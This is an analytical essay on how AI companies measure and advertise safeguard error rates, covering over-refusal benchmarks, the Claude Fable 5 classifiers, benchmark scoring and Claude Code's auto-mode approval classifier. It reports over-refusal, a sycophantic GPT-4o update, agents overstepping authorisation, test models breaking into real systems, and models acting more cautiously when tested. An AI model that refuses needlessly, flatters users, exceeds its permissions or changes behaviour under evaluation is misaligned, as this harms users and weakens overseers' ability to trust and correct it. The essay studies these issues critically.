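Early safety training taught chat models to react to alarming words. Röttger and colleagues (2024) built *XSTest* to test for this. It contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless ones outright. Cui and colleagues (2024) then made a much larger test, *OR-Bench*, by having language models write 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. They found that models that rejected a larger share of toxic requests also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones.

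Companies soon began mentioning refusals when they launched models. In March 2024 Anthropic listed "fewer refusals" among the improvements in its Claude 3 models, and a month later Meta said it had substantially reduced false refusals in Llama 3. In February 2025 Anthropic advertised that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor. Like "95% fewer false positives" in the earlier filter example, that figure doesn't count misses, which here are harmful requests that the model answers.

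Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both mistakes together in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They collected 7.1 million answers to prompts from four benchmarks, and two other language models sorted each answer into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. These are some of their results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
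|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The DeepSeek model refuses least of the five but does by far the worst on harmful requests. Qwen refuses almost as rarely and is safe, while Airavata, an Indian model, does badly on both measures. Across all 21 models, refusal rates had practically no correlation with failure rates on harmful requests (r = −0.03), so a model's refusal rate alone is not evidence of how strong its safeguards are.

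Cutting refusals may still weaken a model's safeguards. With only 21 models, the data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.40, so a moderate trade-off is possible. The models also differ greatly in quality, like the spam filters in Virus Bulletin's tests, so comparing a good model with a bad one reveals little about what happens when a developer loosens either one.

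The two judge models mostly agreed about over-refusal but disagreed substantially about which answers were unsafe. Over-refusal is therefore easier to measure than unsafe answers, which may be one more reason companies like to advertise it.

Meta advertised fewer false refusals, but this does not appear to have weakened the safeguards on its Llama models. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of prompts about minority groups, Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.62% for Llama-2-7B to 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B, while unsafe answers stayed below 0.12%. Meta's claim may well have been true for other kinds of prompts.

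### Fable 5 and the 5% figure

Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 are better documented, because the company changed them several times within a few months and gave figures each time. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations may use. To release Fable 5 to everyone, Anthropic added classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (copying a model's abilities to train a competitor). When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. At the launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

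That figure counts correct and mistaken fallbacks together, and it depends mostly on what people talk about. It is neither a false positive rate nor a refusal rate. If 4% of sessions touched on biology, chemistry or hacking, and the classifiers diverted all of them, the company could truthfully advertise a figure below 5% even though Fable 5 would never answer a biology student's questions about the subject.

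The real filter was close to this. The same announcement says that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back to Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after the launch, though Anthropic fixed that example within days. *It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, for whom the classifier fired at the start of practically every session, including one that consisted of the word "hello!". The average can be below 5% even if the rate is near 100% for a few people. Even a 5% rate can affect many people in total. The article estimates that Claude has 18 to 30 million users, and if each of them had one session, 5% would be 900,000 to 1.5 million.

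Anthropic did not hide the strictness. It called the safeguards stricter than ideal, said they would frustrate some users, and promised to reduce false positives as fast as it could. It also published a result about misses in cybersecurity, where an outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single-message requests for help with attacks. The announcement had no equivalent for biology. (The fallbacks also got in the way of independent benchmark tests, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported.)

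### A safeguard with very few false positives

Fable 5's hidden safeguard, which weakened answers about AI development without telling the user, had the most favorable numbers. Goldman reported Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas it can target an invisible one more narrowly and ship it quickly "with very few false positives".

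The explanation is plausible. If attackers don't know that a filter exists, they won't test its limits, so it needs less of a buffer. But a safeguard that acts on 0.03% of traffic has a low false positive rate whether it is accurate or not. If it acted on 300 out of 1,000,000 requests and all 300 were harmless, its false positive rate would still be 0.03%, but its precision would be zero. Users wouldn't report blocks they couldn't see, so Anthropic would have had to find the mistakes by reviewing the conversations itself.

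After the protests, Anthropic made the safeguard visible, with flagged requests now falling back openly to Opus 4.8. The company warned that keeping the safeguard robust would mean more false positives for a while, according to the part of its statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A company that cared about its false positive rate above everything else would not have accepted this, but Anthropic could no longer realistically stay silent.

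### The July classifier

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended the models for all users and brought Fable 5 back on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) advertises that this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't give a number for the increase.

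This case reversed the usual pattern, because the published figure was the filter's catch rate and the drawbacks for harmless users went unmeasured. The figure also covered only one technique, so it is little help in predicting how well the filter would handle a different one.

By Anthropic's own account, the stricter filter added little safety. The company says the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software vulnerabilities. If so, the 99% figure measures how reliably the filter stops something that posed little danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the report down, but it also says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

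### The safety margin

The behaviour in the Amazon report fell close to what Anthropic calls the safety margin. The company classes requests as clearly harmless, very probably harmless, ambiguous or dual-use (useful to both researchers and attackers), or clearly harmful. The classifier is meant to stop the ambiguous and harmful requests, but it also deliberately blocks the very probably harmless ones, which make up the margin.

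The margin consists of harmless requests that the classifier blocks because they are close to harmful ones. Classifiers misjudge some requests, but with a wide margin a harmful request gets through only if it looks very innocent. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier also reaches only material that is of little use in an attack. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

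Narrowing the margin lowers the false positive rate but raises the miss rate, unless a better classifier makes up for it. A simple model puts numbers on the difference. Suppose the classifier gives every biology question a danger score and blocks those above a threshold t. The scores of harmless questions follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of harmful questions follow a bell curve of the same width around d. A larger d means a better classifier. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

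false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

miss rate = Φ(t − d)

In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85%. The table starts from a launch filter that blocks 95% of harmless biology questions and shows two ways of making that cut. The 95% and both values of d are invented.

| Filter | d | t | Harmless questions blocked | Harmful questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 3 | −1.64 | 95% | 0.0002% |
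| Looser, same classifier | 3 | 1.07 | 14% | 2.7% |
| Looser, better classifier | 4 | 1.07 | 14% | 0.17% |

A developer could announce 85% fewer fallbacks with either of the later filters, even though one misses 16 times as many harmful questions as the other.

Both also miss more harmful requests than the launch filter did. That filter blocked nearly everything, so it missed very little and its miss rate had almost no room to fall. Keeping the miss rate at the launch level in this model would require d to rise from 3 to about 5.7, a very large improvement for several weeks of work. Real attackers also disguise their requests, so those requests would score closer to harmless ones than a bell curve suggests.

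The August filter was probably both better and looser. Anthropic said that the classifier had become better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones and that the boundary had also moved. Without a miss rate for either version, outsiders can't tell how much misses increased.

The change was narrower than one might infer from the 85% figure. It was meant for people who want to understand a lab result or study for an exam, and for doctors and nurses with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, described the update as a loosening that rewrote the safeguards rather than removing them.

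### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with the same biology safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, a document of test results, has a section on how much harmful cybersecurity content the classifiers catch but none on biology, so the share of harmful biology content they miss is again unreported.

For cybersecurity, the card reports both harmful requests missed and harmless ones blocked. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every harmful example in Anthropic's test and blocked significantly less defensive work, such as patching known flaws, than Fable 5's had. An automated attacker got past Fable 5.1 about as rarely as it got past Fable 5. The security firm Gray Swan tried to extract useful information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and succeeded on none of the harmful ones and two of the dual-use ones. By the 3/n rule, zero successes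 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. These results are decent evidence that the cybersecurity filter improved and did not just become more lenient.

Part of the improvement comes from a change in the rules, though. Fable 5.1 may now search source code for vulnerabilities, while its filter still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need to search. Blocking a source code search now counts as a false positive, and allowing one no longer counts as a miss. Meta's figures changed in the same way when it dropped some of its moderation rules. The change is easy to justify, since people who have the source code are more often defenders, but it makes the error rates before and after hard to compare.

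The card also advertises the lowest over-refusal rate of any recent Claude model, 0% for developers using Anthropic's programming interface (API). The table lists this beside the share of harmful requests each model gave some help with, which is 100% minus the "harmless response rate" Anthropic reports.

| Model | Harmless refused, API | Harmful helped, API | Harmless refused, Claude.ai | Harmful helped, Claude.ai |
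|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 3.33% | 1.54% | 0.80% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 3.66% | 0.47% | 1.46% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 3.06% | 0.59% | 0.46% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 5.33% | 0.34% | 0.47% |

These tests left out the classifiers, which is how Fable 5 can have an over-refusal rate of 0.01% in the table when the version people actually used would not say what protein is. Anthropic also reported very low over-refusal in Fable 5's system card at launch. The company states the test conditions, but a reader who sees only "0%" would get a wrong idea of the shipped configuration. The tests also understate that configuration's safety, because in ordinary use the classifiers would stop some of the harmful requests that the model alone helps with.

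On the API, the share of harmful requests that got some help rose by about three quarters between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's perfect score on refusals probably doesn't explain the rise, because Fable 5 already refused only 0.01% of harmless requests and trading away safeguards would have gained almost nothing. Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the request itself and then give practical detail meant to reduce harm, which the company says it deliberately grades strictly.

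The Claude.ai columns come from the consumer website, where Anthropic gives the model written safety instructions before each conversation. All four models refused more harmless requests there and helped with fewer harmful ones. For Fable 5.1, the instructions cut harmful help by 91%, from 5.33% to 0.47%, and led it to refuse an additional 0.34% of harmless requests. The comparison of 21 different models could not show this trade-off, because it did not hold the model constant while changing only the instructions. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on the website, refusals fell by two fifths and harmful help barely changed, as one would expect from a better model.

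In longer conversations without those instructions, Fable 5.1 handled biological weapons worse than Mythos 5. Anthropic says the instructions and the other safeguards made up for some of this. When the model itself declines less reliably, more depends on the biology classifier, the part of the system without a published miss rate.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes its cybersecurity and biology safeguards as strong and directs researchers who need more access to two recently expanded verification programmes, through which vetted organisations can use Mythos. Vetting reduces false positives for the people they affect most without loosening the filter for everyone else. But the result then depends on the vetting, which can also reject legitimate applicants or approve dangerous ones.

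### Did the figures drive the changes to Fable 5?

The August update does reasonably well on the first two tests of cause. At the launch two months earlier, Anthropic said it aimed to reduce false positives, and it gave false positives as the reason for the update. But wanting fewer false positives doesn't mean the company wanted a better number to advertise. The "less than 5%" figure was already flattering, and the company gave no target for it.

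Anthropic would very probably have narrowed the biology filter even if it had never published a percentage, because the safeguards were drawing complaints. Users reported that harmless requests had stopped their work midway, and Fable 5's reluctance to discuss biology became a running joke, as Constantin describes. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month before the launch, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", Goldman reported.

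The earlier changes went the other way. In June, protesters forced the company to replace a safeguard that had few false positives with one that had more, and in July the government forced it to tighten its cybersecurity classifier. Over these months, the company seems to have responded to whoever objected most strongly, and the people harmed by a missed biology request were not there to object.

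### OpenAI's promise to relax ChatGPT

OpenAI announced that it would loosen ChatGPT's restrictions before it published any evidence that doing so was safe. On 14 October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said OpenAI had now mitigated the serious issues and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. From December, he said, ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults who had verified their age.

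OpenAI published the figures 13 days later in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it claimed that month. On a test of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the previous version.

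Unlike a refusal rate, these figures measure failures that can hurt people, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them. But they can't justify relaxing the restrictions, because they describe the model before that change. Altman's reason for removing the old restrictions was that they interfered with harmless conversations, but OpenAI didn't say how often this had happened. Steven Adler, who had once led product safety at OpenAI, complained in The New York Times that the company gave no earlier figures on users in distress, so nobody could tell whether the problem was shrinking.

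OpenAI then missed its December date for the erotic feature. In January 2026 it began to roll out software that estimates whether a user is under 18. In March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the age check had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The public learned of that error rate from journalists rather than from an announcement.

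Altman's post included no refusal rate, and OpenAI seems to have loosened the safeguards because customers were unhappy and it wanted to offer them more. But the case suggests that publicity about harm can slow a company down, since OpenAI made its promise while newspapers and courts were examining what ChatGPT had said to vulnerable people.

### The case for refusing less

Over-refusal harms people, including some whom safeguards are supposed to protect. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to answer someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, because the answer might seem discriminatory. A cybersecurity filter that blocks routine patching leaves flaws open to attackers. If a model won't explain a patient's blood test, the patient may go without an explanation.

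Anthropic also argues that launching with a strict filter gave users more access than holding Fable 5 back for weeks or months while the company refined the biology classifier. A fallback also disrupts users less than a refusal, because Opus 4.8 still answers.

Defenders of fewer refusals also argue that a strict model drives people to less guarded ones. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B answers 0.30% of harmful requests unsafely, and DeepSeek-R1-7B answers 29.71% unsafely. If everyone who makes harmful requests used a model like Llama-3-8B, and 1% of them then moved to one like DeepSeek-R1-7B, the overall share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer would double to about 0.6%.

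Over-refusal mostly drives away people with harmless requests, who do no harm elsewhere, and this weakens the safety argument for reducing it. People with harmful requests leave because the model correctly refused them, and a filter with fewer false positives would still refuse them. Reducing over-refusal keeps a dangerous user from leaving only if that user also makes many harmless requests and would have left because the model refused those. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI backed its changes with a count of how many users had left or where they had gone.

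The argument also depends on what the other tools can do. It is strong for the coding requests that Anthropic's July classifier began to block, since several rival models could find the same vulnerabilities and an attacker lost nothing by switching. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because Anthropic found in its own assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not get anywhere else. If that is right, someone blocked by the biology filter has no equally useful model to switch to.

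## How do benchmark scores affect the safeguards around a model?

Refusals can lower a model's benchmark score as well as drive away customers. Most capability benchmarks, which test skills such as coding or answering science questions, give no credit for a task the model declines. If a model solves 90% of the tasks it attempts but its safeguards make it refuse 20% of the test, it scores 0.8 × 90% = 72% and ranks below a weaker model that refuses nothing and solves 75%.

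The size of the penalty depends on the tester. If a model refuses a share r of the tasks and solves a share a of the rest, and a fallback model solves a share f of the refused ones, then

published score = (1 − r) × a + r × f

where f is zero if refusals count as failures. The table assumes that the refused tasks are no harder than the others.

| How the tester treats refused tasks | Published score | Gain from removing the safeguard |
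|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 72% | 18 points |
| Counts the answers of a fallback model that solves 75% | 87% | 3 points |
| Leaves them out | 90% | None |

If a benchmark counts refusals as failures, a developer that wants to top the ranking has a strong reason to loosen its safeguards. It has much less reason to do so if fallback answers count toward the score. Leaving refused tasks out of the score removes the penalty, but then a model could raise its score by refusing difficult tasks.

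### How testers scored Claude Fable 5

Testers had to choose between these rules in June 2026 because Fable 5's filters diverted most questions about biology and hacking. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, most testers instead used the programming interface, which returned a refusal for flagged requests unless the tester had turned on this fallback.

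The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with the fallback to Opus 4.8 turned on and counted Opus 4.8's answers toward Fable 5's score. Fable 5 came first on the firm's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks, with 64.9 points, 3.5 more than Opus 4.8 and about 5 more than GPT-5.5, the best model from another company. About 8% of the tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, and 2% on a set of the firm's tasks from ordinary jobs.

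By a rough estimate, Opus 4.8's answers earned about 5 of Fable 5's 64.9 points, assuming it did as well on the diverted tasks as on the rest. If the scoring rule had not counted those points, Fable 5 would have scored about 60, roughly level with GPT-5.5 and behind Opus 4.8. But removing the safeguards would have added only about 0.3 points to the score that Artificial Analysis published.

Vals AI, another testing company, published scores under both rules. It ran the tests with the fallback to Opus 4.8 on because Fable 5 refused many questions, most often in biology and cybersecurity, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Counting the refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore given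 about two in five of the correct answers counted in the higher GPQA score.

On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long practical tasks, the testers reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and 22.0% when the testers included those that Opus 4.8 had taken over. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher by either measure, so the safeguards did not lower Fable 5's rank here. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5. Those evaluations use private questions, which the foundation did not want to hand over because Anthropic required 30 days' storage of everything users sent.

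These results do not seem to have made Anthropic loosen its filters. The company narrowed the biology filter two months later, but it gave false positives as the reason. It also had little to gain from looser filters in rankings that counted fallback answers. Artificial Analysis used the same rule for Fable 5.1 in September, when older models produced about 4% of the output. A company whose safeguards refuse requests instead of passing them to a second model would feel much more pressure to loosen its safeguards.

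### Testing with the safeguards off

A company can also avoid the penalty by testing its model without the safeguards. Anthropic's system card for the June launch covers both Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards off, and Fable 5, with them on. Anthropic wrote that it chose between them according to context and labelled each result. Most of the results are for Mythos 5, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. Where the card gives scores for both, Fable 5 usually scores slightly lower. On the coding test Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts hit a refusal and continued with Opus 4.8, as Digital Applied (2026) reported from the card.

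These labels show which results apply to the shipped configuration. Qihoo 360 gave the antivirus laboratories no such label. But Anthropic's labels don't cover its competitors' scores. Anthropic takes most of those from the competitors' own publications or from public leaderboards, so one row of a table may compare a model with its safeguards on to one with them off.

The right setting depends on the purpose of the test. Customers need to know how well the version they can buy works, while someone assessing a model's danger needs to know what it could do if an attacker got past the safeguards. With its filters set to block requests, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests. That result is good evidence about the filters, but it doesn't measure the model's hacking skills. When Anthropic tested in July whether Claude Opus 5 could run a propaganda campaign, it used a "helpful-only"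 version because the fully trained model refused.

### The 2026 testing incidents

Testing a capable model without its safeguards can be dangerous. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was asked to retrieve a hidden piece of data by breaking into a practice machine and was told that it had no internet access, but the connection was open.

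*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately runs such tests without the filters and monitoring of its public models because it wants to measure what the underlying model can do. The models tested still had their safety training. Anthropic said this approach is safe only if the test is properly contained, and in a later assessment it called the practice standard for cybersecurity tests.

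Anthropic treats the open connection as a separate fault. It resulted from a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the network had been sealed as intended. It also found that Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so either protection alone would probably have prevented those three. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely been relying on a single layer of defence.

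The models' behaviour was also a cause. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but by September it had concluded that the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. In another case, which involved no network fault, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, again without the cybersecurity safeguards, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

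Anthropic publishes some of its hacking scores, but it would need to run the tests without filters even if it published none, because the results help it decide how strong the filters must be. Publicity is therefore a poor explanation for switching the filters off. Anthropic has since added a monitor that ends the task and alerts a person if a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It also asks outside testers to keep tests offline by default. A model that stays inside the environment can still attempt the tests without filters.

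### Safety scores that rise with capability

Companies also publish scores on benchmarks of safety itself, and a developer may treat a good score as a pass mark for releasing a model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether such scores go up simply because models become more capable. If so, a developer could pass by training a bigger model, without improving any safeguard. Presenting that as progress on safety is what they call safetywashing. Their method had three steps:

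1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put all the scores on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that best separates the models. This sum captured about 71% of the variation and served as each model's capability score.
3. They compared the ranking by capability with the ranking on each safety benchmark. The measure they used, Spearman correlation, is 100% if two rankings are identical, about zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

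In every row below, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get past safeguards | −31% |
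| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 68% with each other.

A scoring formula can produce this effect by itself. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence,

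Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but reports 85% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. The second model is worse calibrated, but its score is about four times as good only because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues recommend using the calibration error alone when comparing models.

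A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful, since a more capable model may really repeat fewer falsehoods. Scores for jailbreak resistance, the test closest to what a filter does, did not rise with capability. The risk is that a company advertises a better truthfulness score while its model becomes easier to jailbreak.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a larger study of 53 models and 56 benchmarks. BBQ, for example, is meant to measure bias. A question might say that Maria and John go to the gym and ask which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did, and it is often the only bias result that companies report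 when they launch a model.

### When the pass mark rewards refusing

Benchmarks of harmful requests create a different pressure, because a model can score well on them by refusing more requests of every kind. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that no single "safety" ability could summarise them. One factor explained 47% of the differences between models, while three factors, labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

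Among 134 models, those that did better on two tests of refusing harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, tended to do worse on the over-refusal test OR-Bench-Hard. The correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77. Al Hasan and Biswas had found practically no such trade-off among 21 open-weight models, but the newer result deserves more weight because it covers more models. Desai and colleagues also found a strong inverse relationship. The choice of prompts may explain part of the disagreement.

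A pass mark for refusing harmful requests therefore probably encourages over-refusal, while an advertised low refusal rate has the opposite effect. This evidence again comes from comparing different models, not from testing what happens when one developer changes its own model.

A badly chosen formula can even reward a check that makes no distinctions at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision with recall. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives

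F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than the constant answer, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The constant answer would score only 0.5 if the metric averaged the share of safe records labeled correctly and the share of unsafe records labeled correctly.

A model might also be more cautious during a safety test than in ordinary use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this by telling models that they were being tested and should be extra cautious on some of the questions. They detected at least 80% of these cases from unusual patterns in the answers, with a false positive rate of 10%. This method could help an auditor notice that a company has tested a different configuration from the one it shipped.

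### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because of good test results, even though some of its own testers had doubts. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how metrics contributed to the release of a sycophantic model update at two stages. During training, the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the launch, automated tests generally looked good and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the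 model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had no score to weigh against the good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

More general tests of ability would probably not have helped. Ren and colleagues had found a year earlier that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

The ratings and test results were internal, and OpenAI did not actively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. The case therefore shows a company relying too much on its own metrics rather than weakening a check to improve an advertised figure. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block a launch over testers' concerns even when the metrics look good.

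## Can published error rates justify replacing human approval of AI agents?

Anthropic had figures for both kinds of mistake when it let a classifier approve the actions of its programming agent, Claude Code, in place of users. It introduced this feature, called auto mode, as an option in March 2026. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described it as safer than skipping the checks altogether but still recommended using it only in isolated environments. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several paid plans.

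People who face many approval prompts tend to stop reading them, much as doctors stop reading drug alerts. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Inattention matters because coding agents sometimes overstep. The company's internal incident log includes Claude trying to alter a live database and deleting shared branches of code after misreading an instruction.

### Two stages

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude may read files and edit those in the user's project without review, since reading changes nothing and users can check edits afterwards. The classifier examines most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the two stages:

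1. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
2. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it at more length and either confirms the block or lets the action through.

After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions by its employees' agents, on artificial attempts to leak data, and on real "overeager" actions, in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

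| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage works like a higher threshold. It reviews only actions the first stage has blocked, so it can reduce false positives but cannot reduce misses, and may add to them. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the second stage would release about 809 harmless ones and one of the ten dangerous ones.

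Auto mode would be hard to use without a low false positive rate. At a rate of 8.5%, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions on average, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. A low rate lets the agent work alone for hours, so Anthropic had a reason to accept more misses whether or not it published the rate.

### Only 52 dangerous actions

The classifier missed about nine of 52 overeager actions, a rate of 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The false positive rate is far more certain, at between 0.3% and 0.5%, because harmless actions are easy to collect. Anthropic would need about 600 real overeager actions to estimate the miss rate to within three percentage points.

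The 52 actions also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set leaves out actions that nobody noticed. Because employees had caught some of these actions themselves, the set can't show whether people or the classifier would catch more.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Careful users should have their biggest advantage over a classifier in these cases, because they know what they meant.

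In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched the checks off, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully reviewed every action.

### What the approval rate shows

In August, Anthropic cited a 97% approval rate for permission prompts, which is weak evidence that reviewers are careless. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions.

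Anthropic also pointed out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. But users can reject a plan for reasons other than danger, such as preferring a different design. The approval rate for commands had been 93% in March. Users may have become less attentive since then, Claude may have proposed better commands, or the pickiest users may have stopped relying on prompts.

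Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had created a standing rule that let some shell commands run without their approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. Auto mode sets aside the broadest rules, so the classifier adds a check that users with those rules didn't have before.

When auto mode became the default, users who had never changed their settings, and still approved actions one by one, moved to it automatically. Users who had already chosen another default kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch. Those whose settings skipped all checks therefore had to opt in, even though they were the most certain to benefit.

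### The tester study

Anthropic's most striking evidence comes from 1,053 professional testers it hired through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

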